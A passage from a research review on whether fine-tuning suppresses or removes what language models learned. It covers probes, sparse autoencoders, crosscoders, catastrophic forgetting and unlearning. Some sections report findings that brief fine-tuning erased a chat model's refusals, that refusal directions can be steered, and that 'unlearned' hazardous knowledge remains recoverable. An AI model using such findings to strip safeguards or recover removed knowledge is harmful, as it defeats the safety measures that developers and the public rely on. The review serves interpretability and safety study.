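| Output stops using the old rules | Steady gradient | ∝ 1/η | 10 times slower |
| Old representation decays | Accumulated noise | ∝ 1/η² | 100 times slower |
| Old representation decays | Weight decay | ∝ 1/(ηλ) | 10 times slower |

Lowering the learning rate thus protects old features much better against noise than against weight decay. If a developer fine-tunes slowly to preserve them, weight decay may become the larger threat.

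Another method pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, moving each one a fraction ηλ of the way at every step. With a strong enough pull, the weights stopped drifting from those values, and the probes stayed almost perfectly accurate for the whole run. A weak pull only delayed the loss of probe accuracy. Neither the pull nor weight decay changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output, and even the strongest pull left only slightly more of them in the end. Suppressing the behaviour takes only a small change in the weights, so they can stay close to their pretrained values while the behaviour disappears.

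### Relearning before and after the drift

To test relearning, Luo and colleagues took copies of the network from different points in fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. They counted the steps each copy took to bring the share of deleted rules back above 45%, and compared these counts with the number of steps taken by a network that started from random weights.

Copies taken after suppression but before the drift relearned levels 2 to 4 faster than the new network, and their advantage was greatest at the highest levels. The latest copies kept an advantage only at the top level and took longer than the new network on the three lower levels. By the definition used here, the lower rules had changed from dormant to removed. These results come from a single training run.

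Relearning slowed while the probes were still almost perfect, because retraining had to undo more and more suppression. Relearning speed can therefore show when a representation was lost only if it is combined with a probe.

### New rules instead of fewer

Changing a game rule, unlike narrowing the range of moves, contradicts what the model learned. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues studied such a change by replacing all the rules at one level with new random ones and leaving the other levels alone.

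At first, the network could predict only what followed from the levels below the change. When the change was at the very bottom, its predictions were briefly little better than guessing. It then worked back up through the levels, which took much longer than the initial adjustment. The lower the change, the more levels it had to relearn. The rules above the change were the same as before, but a network can't apply a rule about A and B until it can recognise them.

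This experiment doesn't show whether the network had lost the old rules. The overlap scores measured only how well it represented the new grammar, and the network could have kept the old grouping of letters without using it.

The comparison with board games is also imperfect. Replacing an entire level of a grammar is far more drastic than a change like NoMidFlip, which affects only the middle discs of long lines. And if developers narrowed the legal moves in Othello but kept the flipping rule, the model would still have to track flips to predict the remaining moves, so training would maintain that part of its board representation. The grammar results suggest slow decay only for features the new games never use, such as the value of a square where nobody plays any more.

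### From two languages to one

To test whether the same holds for natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents that switched randomly between English and French from one sentence to the next. Machine translation produced about half of the sentences. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on English alone, running both pretraining and fine-tuning for 100,000 steps each.

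The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To test whether it still represented French, the researchers compared its activations for real French sentences with those for word-shuffled versions. If the two become similar, the activations no longer reflect how the words fit together. This similarity rose rapidly only after step 100. The model could also still continue French passages in English after it had stopped writing French itself.

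Another test measured how much a relevant context helped the model compared with random sentences in the same language. Up to about step 100, French context helped as much as English context did. By the end of fine-tuning, it helped only slightly more than it would help a model that had never seen French.

The relearning test included the right control, a model trained only on English:

| Starting point | How quickly French returned |
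|---|---|
| After 100 steps of English | Almost immediately |
| After 1,000 steps or more | Much more slowly, almost like the English-only model |
| English-only model | Slowly, but faster than from random weights |
| Random weights | Slowest |

The English-only model's lead over random weights shows how much English helps with learning French. After 1,000 steps, the fine-tuned model had little advantage over the English-only model, so most of what was specific to French was gone. Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did experiments with English and Turkish, whose grammars have much less in common than those of English and French.

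These experiments support the order of events better than the explanation for it. By step 100, the model had seen only about 3.3 million tokens of English, or 0.1% of the amount in pretraining. Weight decay can't be responsible, because 1/(ηλ) was about 170,000 steps and runs without decay gave similar results. But noise also had little time to have an effect. Under the square law, 1,000 steps at this learning rate produce only as much random movement as 360 steps at the standard rate in the grammar experiments. Repeating the bilingual test at several learning rates could show whether noise was the cause, but Luo and colleagues don't report doing so.

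Another possible explanation involves the vocabulary. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace much of the forgetting in language models to the output embeddings of tokens missing from the new data. An output embedding is the vector a model uses to score a token as a candidate for the next one. The bilingual model used the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so English training could have damaged its ability to read French words by lowering their scores. Deleting grammar rules would cause less of this damage because the remaining rules still use nearly all the letters. Giving the bilingual model separate input and output vectors would test this explanation.

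### Signs of the same pattern in larger models

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on about 835,000 Python files. They had rewritten the files to use a single style, either for indentation or for inserting values into text, but left the programs otherwise unchanged. After 30,000 steps, they found a similar gap between suppression and forgetting only "in limited cases". Formatting is a small part of what a coding model knows, so this is weak evidence about larger skills.

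More evidence comes from how forgetting depends on the learning rate. Suppose two models have made the same progress on a new task, so that ηt, the learning rate times the number of training steps, is the same for both. Random drift depends on η²t, which is η times ηt, so the model with the lower learning rate should have drifted less.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that, in four one-billion-parameter models compared at the same training loss, higher learning rates had rotated the residual stream further from the base model's and damaged general abilities more. The practical effect can be large. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compared two settings that differed by about one percentage point on a new task and nine points on old ones.

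*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting only up to a point in small models that learned English and then Spanish. Below that point, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if the updates push steadily in one direction. If noise caused all of the forgetting, further reductions should have kept helping, so the remaining forgetting probably comes from learning the new task itself.

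Slow drift can't be the whole explanation in the larger models. Rofin and colleagues found that representations rotated quickly in the first steps of fine-tuning and that most of the learning rate's effect arose then. Their explanation is that a larger step rotates the representation in proportion to its size but reduces the loss less than proportionally, so reaching the same loss with larger steps takes more rotation, even without a long random walk. Rotation alone doesn't remove a feature, as the harmfulness probes showed, so some of this early change may have moved features without removing them.

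## Do full-size language models keep what post-training stops them from saying?

Chat models go through more varied post-training than the small models in these experiments, and it makes some of their answers worse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether such models still contain the information needed to answer well. Laubrock asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI had written a German text, then compared their answers with linear probes on their activations. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus series and had 4 to 12 billion parameters, making them much larger than Othello-GPT but much smaller than the leading commercial models.

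### Who wrote this text?

The test used 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the AI ones on the same topics. Laubrock scored each text by the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers:

score = log P("AI") − log P("human")

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well these scores separate AI texts from human ones, regardless of the threshold chosen. It is 0 at chance, 1 if the AI text scores higher in about 76% of random pairs of one AI and one human text, and negative if human texts tend to score higher.

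| d′ | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on word frequencies | 1.73 | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Probes on the models (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Base models' answers (mean) | −0.27 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Post-trained models' answers (mean) | −0.47 | −0.29 | 0.01 |

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, but sensitivity fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations, so the decline holds on average but not for every model.

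The base models were already poor at judging authorship. Their answers had a mean d′ of about 0.09, and post-training lowered it to −0.25. Before post-training, then, the models' answers mostly didn't use the authorship feature, so there was little good judgment to suppress. The clearest exception is Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, where d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

A habit of answering "human" shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't produce a negative d′. The post-trained models must have read some cues backwards. On the chat messages, most of them treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this set used more verbs than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests they relied on an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal. Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt helped in most of the tests, but the post-trained models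 still did worse than their base models in all five direct comparisons.

Larger models may do better. In a pilot study, four commercial models, including the two that wrote the AI chat messages, each labeled at most 16% of those messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the AI messages from the rest fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90.

Post-training also changed how much the models' scores depended on the stated share of AI texts. When that share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's score should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this difference arises because the post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general.

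### Early layers, but not the text itself

For some of the models, the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the drop in OLMo 2 and Apertus came during supervised fine-tuning, and the later preference and reinforcement-learning stages added almost nothing. Laubrock therefore combined the base and supervised checkpoints, first by stitching layers together and then by patching activations at layer 16 of 32. These are the results for Apertus:

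| Apertus, textbook summaries | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest base | −0.50 |
| First 8 layers base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Base model with fine-tuned activations for the text | 0.43 |
| Base model with fine-tuned activations for the question | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned model with base activations for the text | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model with base activations for the question | 0.41 |

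Eight early layers determined the stitching result, whereas if there were a wrapper in the last layers, the upper layers would have determined it. But halfway through the network, swapping activations at the positions of the question and answer cue after the text changed the result completely, while swapping them at the positions of the text itself had almost no effect.

These findings are compatible because every layer processes every position in the prompt. The early layers process the question as well as the text, and attention at the question then gathers information from the text. Fine-tuning can change which information the model gathers, or how it uses that information, without changing how it represents the text. The change is therefore in the readout, which starts early in the network.

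The exact location is less certain. The first hybrid scored −0.50, far below the fine-tuned model's −0.04, so the effect of fine-tuning alone doesn't explain its score. Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and found no such overshoot on a test of factual statements. But those judgments were far from chance, whereas a small disturbance can easily reorder texts that a model barely separates. The evidence from OLMo 2 is cleaner. Putting the first six fine-tuned layers into the base model moved its score from −0.12 to −0.48, close to the fine-tuned model's −0.50. On the chat messages, however, eight fine-tuned layers did not reproduce the effect in either model, and 16 were needed.

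The Apertus results from patching at other layers also weaken the claim that the text representation played no part. The fine-tuned activations for the text carried 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12, and none of it from layer 14 onwards. In OLMo 2, they carried none of it at any layer.

### Evidence against pure preservation

Some of the information did weaken. Laubrock trained new probes on the post-trained models at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. In four of the six families, the new probes in the upper third of the network were less accurate than the base models' probes on at least one type of text. The largest drop was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. Because the probes were refitted, rotation alone can't explain the loss.

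At the text positions, probes trained on one version of a model worked on the other with an average loss of at most 0.15. This small loss may overstate how well the representations were preserved, because on the textbook summaries the probes reached the maximum possible score 89% of the time, and a representation could lose a fair amount before the score fell. A loss would be easier to detect in the chat messages, where the largest was 0.16.

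Gemma 3 changed more than the others. Laubrock compared activations using centered kernel alignment, which is 1 if two models arrange the same inputs identically. At text positions, the alignment was at least 0.97 in the OLMo and Apertus models, but it fell as low as 0.42 in the two Gemma models, with medians of 0.80 and 0.83. Rotating the whole activation space doesn't affect this measure, so Gemma's change was more than the kind of rotation after which Tsatsos's frozen probes still worked. The authorship probes still carried over, so the change in Gemma's text representations was mostly in something other than what those probes detect.

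Nobody outside the project can check the authorship results directly. The students have not agreed to have their messages published, the newspaper articles are confidential, and the textbook summaries are copyrighted.

### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Laubrock therefore repeated the main tests on public data, using 748 pairs of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The models had to answer whether each statement was true. The highest possible d′ was 4.54.

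| | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In every base model, a probe could read the truth perfectly from the last position. Four of the six gave poor answers anyway, and post-training repaired them. (The two Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False" combined, so their low scores are less reliable.)

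The base models seem to have failed to process the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43 respectively. Its direction tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of negation. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe reached 0.69 and 3.05.

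Fine-tuning thus changed more than the readout here. In OLMo 2, Laubrock replaced only the base model's layer-12 activations for the statement with those from the fine-tuned model, which produced 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could already use a well-encoded negated statement, and fine-tuning had improved the encoding. In Apertus, the same swap produced at most 23%, and most of the repair appeared at the answer cue, so the same training stage can evidently fix the same fault in different places.

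### What 2,000 labels can do

A plausible reason for the opposite outcomes is that fine-tuning trained the models to make one judgment but not the other. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added authorship judgments of German news articles.

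| d′ of the answers | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

After training with correct labels, the model was good at detecting AI writing in news and fairly good in textbook summaries, but worse than chance in chat messages. The cues that mark AI writing in news indicate the opposite in chats, and a probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats in reverse. The model's answers to individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with that probe's scores after training with correct labels, and 0.04 after training with random labels.

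Meanwhile, the representation barely changed. Probes trained on the chats scored 1.32 in the model with correct labels and 1.42 in the base model. The model kept the information it needed to judge chats but learned to use other information instead. This resembles case A of the toy network, except that the readout was redirected rather than just switched off.

The experiment doesn't explain the original decline. Training on the conversations alone left the textbook score at −0.12, while OLMo 2's official supervised stage, which used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights, lowered it to −0.50. The experiment shows that labels can set the direction of a readout, but some other part of the official training must have pushed it in the wrong direction.

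### Reusing the base model's dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tracks many properties at once, whereas a probe tracks one. It writes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If a dictionary trained on the base model can also reconstruct the chat model's activations, fine-tuning has probably added few new directions.

Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its fine-tuned version too. *Gemma Scope* (2024) inserted base-model autoencoders into the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and they raised its prediction error almost as little as autoencoders trained on that model. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" old features and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter less for predicting the next token. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that this transfer also works, except at the deepest layer, in a diffusion language model, which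 fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

But transfer broke down in the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well on average but fit one important direction poorly. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reconstructed the direction that controls refusal in a Gemma chat model. The chat autoencoder's version had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, and the base autoencoder's had 0.86. Squaring these values shows that they captured about 96% and 74% of the direction.

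*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well autoencoders from base models transfer, using six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so the change of text had the larger effect.

Galichin and colleagues then asked whether transfer works simply because the two models' activations are nearly identical. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the cosine similarity between them was below 0.9. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the dictionary features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary stays useful but its features become active in different contexts.

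However, the overlap score is hard to interpret because it has no baseline for the turnover that would occur without any meaningful change. An autoencoder keeps only the strongest few entries, so a small shift in the activations can replace some of them.

Galichin and colleagues' other measure doesn't rule out new features. They divided the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the chat model by the difference between the two models' activations, and got ratios of 0.3 to 0.7. They take any ratio below 1 as a sign that the old dictionary captures what changed. But if two activations of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their squared difference is a fifth of their squared length. A ratio of 0.5 then leaves an error equal to a tenth of the squared length, which could easily include a new feature.

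Their strongest evidence comes from a causal test in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 base-dictionary features that were most specific to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. Adding this approximation to the chat model's activations made it refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Features picked in the same way from the base model's activations almost never caused refusals, and the two sets of 64 had only 5 features in common. Old features therefore contribute to refusal in new contexts. But the approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length.

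Narrower training appears to shift fewer features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a chat model on mathematical reasoning and reports that most of the change was in a small part of the dictionary.

### Features that only looked new

Researchers can search for new features directly with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from both models at once. Each entry has one activation but two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If the base direction has zero length, the entry is "chat-only", which earlier researchers took as a sign that fine-tuning had introduced the concept.

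Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that the way crosscoders are trained can produce chat-only entries for concepts that both models share. Standard crosscoders are trained with a penalty proportional to the length of each direction, which causes two errors.

The first, complete shrinkage, deletes a weak contribution. Suppose a concept contributes an amount a to a model's activations. If the entry is active at a strength of 1, training chooses the length d that minimises

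(a − d)² + λd,

where λ is the size of the penalty. The best length is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a concept that contributes 1.0 in the chat model gets a length of 0.75. If it contributes 0.2 in the base model, it gets a length of zero there and looks new.

The second error, latent decoupling, splits one concept in two. A shared entry with one direction for each model adds exactly as much to the training loss as two separate entries, one for each model, that are active on the same inputs. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and if the crosscoder learns the separate ones, the concept appears once as chat-only and once as base-only.

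Minder and colleagues checked the 3,176 chat-only entries of a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B by measuring how well each one also explained the base model's activations. Most failed the check because they explained those activations too. The team then trained a crosscoder with no length penalty that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries, so duplicates take up some of the limited places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed the same check.

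The remaining entries were easy to interpret. Some responded to false claims by the user, others to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing. They also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the more chat-specific half of 3,176 entries to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's upper layers. This halved the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own over the first nine tokens measured. Adding the less chat-specific entries instead closed only 6% of the gap.

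About 40% of the chat-only entries were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. This fits Laubrock's finding that post-training acts on the positions after the text, though Laubrock's prompts contained no such markers.

A chat-only entry can represent a feature that the base model already has but that fine-tuning makes active on new inputs. Suppose the base model has an apology direction that is active only in apologies, and fine-tuning makes it active on harmful requests too. On those requests, only the chat model's activations contain the direction. Because each crosscoder entry has the same activation for both models, the crosscoder needs a separate entry for this case, with a base direction of zero. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a new concept, so their results don't contradict feature drift.

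Crosscoders can also identify features that fine-tuning suppresses. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning for reasoning reused shared features and suppressed those found only in the base model, while general performance dropped sharply. Because a crosscoder reads only activations, it can't show whether the suppressed features were dormant or removed.

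*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) compares base and fine-tuned models without using a dictionary. It splits the output of each fine-tuned layer into what the base layer would have produced from the same input and the remainder. Scaling the remainder up or down changes the model's behaviour. In Llama 2 13B, increasing it by 25% raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The split is exact by definition and would work for any two networks of the same shape, so it doesn't show that the old computation still matters.

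### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave a trace in its activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, each with one unusual property, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. It ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens.

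That average was enough to identify what a model had been trained on. For the cake model, it corresponded to words such as "Culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model write baking instructions in response to ordinary requests. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at naming the general subject of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details, as an agent that could only chat with the models.

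The bias also made the models worse on unrelated data. When the researchers removed it, performance on that data improved without retraining, though performance on the fine-tuning data fell. Part of what looked like forgetting was therefore interference from the shift that fine-tuning had added. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the bias, but in some cases the model then learned the intended property less well.

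A constant shift δ adds w·δ to every score from a frozen probe, which leaves the AUC unchanged but can push many inputs across a fixed threshold. The probe's accuracy could therefore fall to near chance even if its scores still rank the inputs perfectly. Fine-tuning a board-game model on a single changed rule is also narrow training, so anyone probing it should report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUC.

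The paper warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may represent chat models poorly, because chat models are trained on far more varied data. For the same reason, the cake model's interference may not explain what general post-training does.

### Refusal depends on how it was taught

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that different ways of teaching a model the same behaviour can produce different mechanisms. If post-training only switched existing features on and off, the mechanism might be the same each time. Nguyen and colleagues taught three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) to refuse harmful requests in three ways: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

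Each model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. All three training methods produced directions that differed from the base model's and from one another. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

The parts of the network that mattered also differed. In Llama, after plain imitation, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. Training with reasoning weakened that head's effect, and the MLP in layer 31 then had the largest. In Qwen3, MLPs had the largest effects regardless of the training method.

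ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000, although Nguyen and colleagues present the training method as the only thing that varied. The comparison between training with and without reasoning is better controlled and shows a larger difference. Timing may explain some of that difference, since a model that reasons first doesn't have to settle on a refusal by the end of the prompt. The rankings of individual components are also unstable in places. For Gemma, they changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts, except after training with reasoning.

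Despite these results, the models may have kept what they knew about harmful subjects. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which post-training changed the refusal direction but preserved representations of knowledge. In their own patching experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found effects on refusal from the first layer in almost every model, which they attribute to concepts of harm from pretraining. This is weak evidence that the knowledge remains, because activations that early may reflect little more than the words in the prompt.

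### Why a board state is harder to keep

Information about authorship is easy to preserve. On the chat messages, word frequencies separated the texts better than the probes did, and a probe on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached a d′ of 1.48. By Garg's standard, the probe scores no higher than the floor. An authorship probe that still works after post-training therefore shows that the words are still readable, but not that any computation learned in pretraining has survived.

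Text also contains many cues to its authorship, so losing some of them does little harm. If the cues are independent and equally useful, d′ is proportional to the square root of their number. If fine-tuning destroyed a tenth of the cues in the newspaper segments, d′ would fall only from 2.66 to about 2.52. In Othello, by contrast, a disc's colour can depend on a single flip, and one wrong disc can change which moves are legal. A model also has to recompute the board after every move, so damage to its disc-flipping rules would cause errors throughout the game.

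Handling negated statements is more like tracking a board, because the model has to combine a fact with the word "not". Tracking which object is in which box is also more like it, and that skill survived fine-tuning on arithmetic. But a negated statement about a city takes only one such step, while the board after 30 moves depends on 30. The autoencoder results don't show whether features that need many steps survive, because they average over ordinary text, where a feature as specialised as one square of a board would hardly affect the average.

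The layout of the input also matters. Laubrock's text came first and the question after it, so Laubrock could separate the representation from the readout, and post-training could change one while mostly leaving the other alone. A game record has no question at the end, and each move is both part of the record and the point where the model predicts the next one. The board representation and its readout therefore share the same positions and can be separated only by layer.

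## When does further training destroy what a model had learned?

Researchers have known since at least 1989 that a network trained on one task and then on another can lose most of its accuracy on the first, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Accuracy measures behaviour, and a change in the readout can lower it as much as a loss of knowledge can, so a drop in accuracy does not show that the knowledge is gone, despite the name.

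### Image networks and successive tasks

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used refitted probes to distinguish features that were destroyed from features that were still present but no longer used correctly. They divided 100 classes of images into ten tasks and trained a network on one task after another. By the end, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a new linear probe on the final network still reached 64.8%. Refitting therefore left 17.4 of the 61.4 lost points, about 28%, unrecovered. In a network four times as wide, accuracy fell just as far, but the probe reached 70.5%.

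A refitted probe can overstate how much a network retains, because shapes and textures learned for later tasks also help to classify the old images. With another loss function, the probe's accuracy on the first task even rose during later training. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the drop in a probe's accuracy on a task with the gain from training on that task. If a probe scores 55% before the network trains on a task, 82% just after, and 60% at the end, it has lost 22 of the 27 points that the task added, or 81%. Hess and colleagues found that, by this measure, forgetting tends to be as severe in representations as in outputs.

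Kotha and colleagues (2024) found that a different prompt restored capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have erased from language models, as cited in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). Those capabilities must have been gated rather than removed, since a prompt doesn't change the weights.

### Facts about invented people

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a drop in accuracy was real forgetting. They invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, and pretrained a model on statements about half of them. They then taught the model to answer questions about those people, and later about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and it ended at about 20%.

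To see what the model still stored, they retrained copies on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. The facts were random, so learning one person's birthday can't reveal another's. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%. Of a drop of about 80 points, only about four were real, or a twentieth. (The original drop counted only the first token of each answer, while the recovery test required the whole answer. Using the stricter measure for both would make the real share no larger.)

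That small share comes from gentle training, with an initial learning rate 200 times lower than in pretraining. Zheng and colleagues also describe a chat model whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0% after brief fine-tuning, then returned to about 99% after training on ten refusals. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a few examples might teach from scratch.

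Palit and colleagues studied what hides such facts. They split the possible answers to each question, such as hometowns, into two halves, and gave people in group A answers from one half and people in group B answers from the other. They pretrained a model on both groups, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. Recall then partly recovered, although fine-tuning included no facts about A, and finally declined slowly.

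This example shows the difference between the collapse and the decline. Suppose a person in group A comes from Boston, and the model scores Boston at 5, Denver, which is in the same half, at 3, and every town in the other half at 1. Early fine-tuning adds 6 to the score of every town in the other half, so the model names one of those towns, but it still ranks Boston above Denver. Subtracting the 6 restores the right answer. If slower changes later raise Denver's score to 5.5, subtracting the 6 no longer restores the right answer, because the model has lost the information that distinguished Boston from Denver.

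Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in their model's scores over all of A's facts of the same kind. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. An average over many people can't supply any one person's hometown, so the model must still have had it stored.

The partial recovery happens because normalisation layers hold the activations at a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that identifies each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, this shrinkage makes its answers worse, and training undoes the shift.

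In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, old facts recovered while the model learned random facts about invented people, but not while it learned which companies make real products. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not reverse it. Removing one direction from the update to each weight matrix still restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Some recovery is expected because the edit undoes part of the fine-tuning, but the edited model also recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new facts.

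The new data thus affect what kind of forgetting occurs. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start, without a reversible collapse. A small decline of this kind can be worse than a large collapse because more of it is permanent. Higher learning rates also deepened the reversible collapse, so some of the extra forgetting they cause can be reversed.

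### When the model has no room left

A model that has used all its storage capacity can't learn more without losing some of what it had learned. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. By these estimates, a model with 6 million weights could hold 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes.

*Forgetting in Language Models* compared two models of the same size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. Both then trained on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the other could improve only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty. Some models built to be cheap to run have trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so the same problem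 could affect models in practical use.

Long pretraining can also make a model more easily damaged by later fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the weights where small changes raise the loss more steeply. Neither study identifies which features the models lost. *Forgetting in Language Models* measured only performance. Rofin and colleagues also tracked how far the models' representations had moved, but a feature can move without being lost.

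### Deleting knowledge on purpose

Unlearning methods try to remove chosen knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, while leaving the rest intact. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give a strict definition of success. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, then

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed this fact, the weights would give no clue as to whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

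Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One raises the model's error on the unwanted facts, another disrupts its activations on the unwanted subject, and the third trains it on wrong answers. They then took facts that reveal little about one another, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. For all three methods, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, as long as the unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

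The 88% recovery somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple choice and a model can get some right by guessing. Suppose each question has four options and the original model scores 70%. A model with no knowledge left would still score about 25%, which would count as a 36% recovery. An 88% recovery is a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

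Deeb and Roger also warn that knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining. An evaluation that first plants facts by fine-tuning could therefore overstate how well an unlearning method works. Probes are not a reliable check either. They had little success on models whose activations had been disrupted, yet some prompts could still bring out the knowledge, so it was dormant, as in case B of the toy network. Marosi and Antal's 2026 chess experiments also suggest dormancy, since gradient ascent left a skill especially easy to recover.

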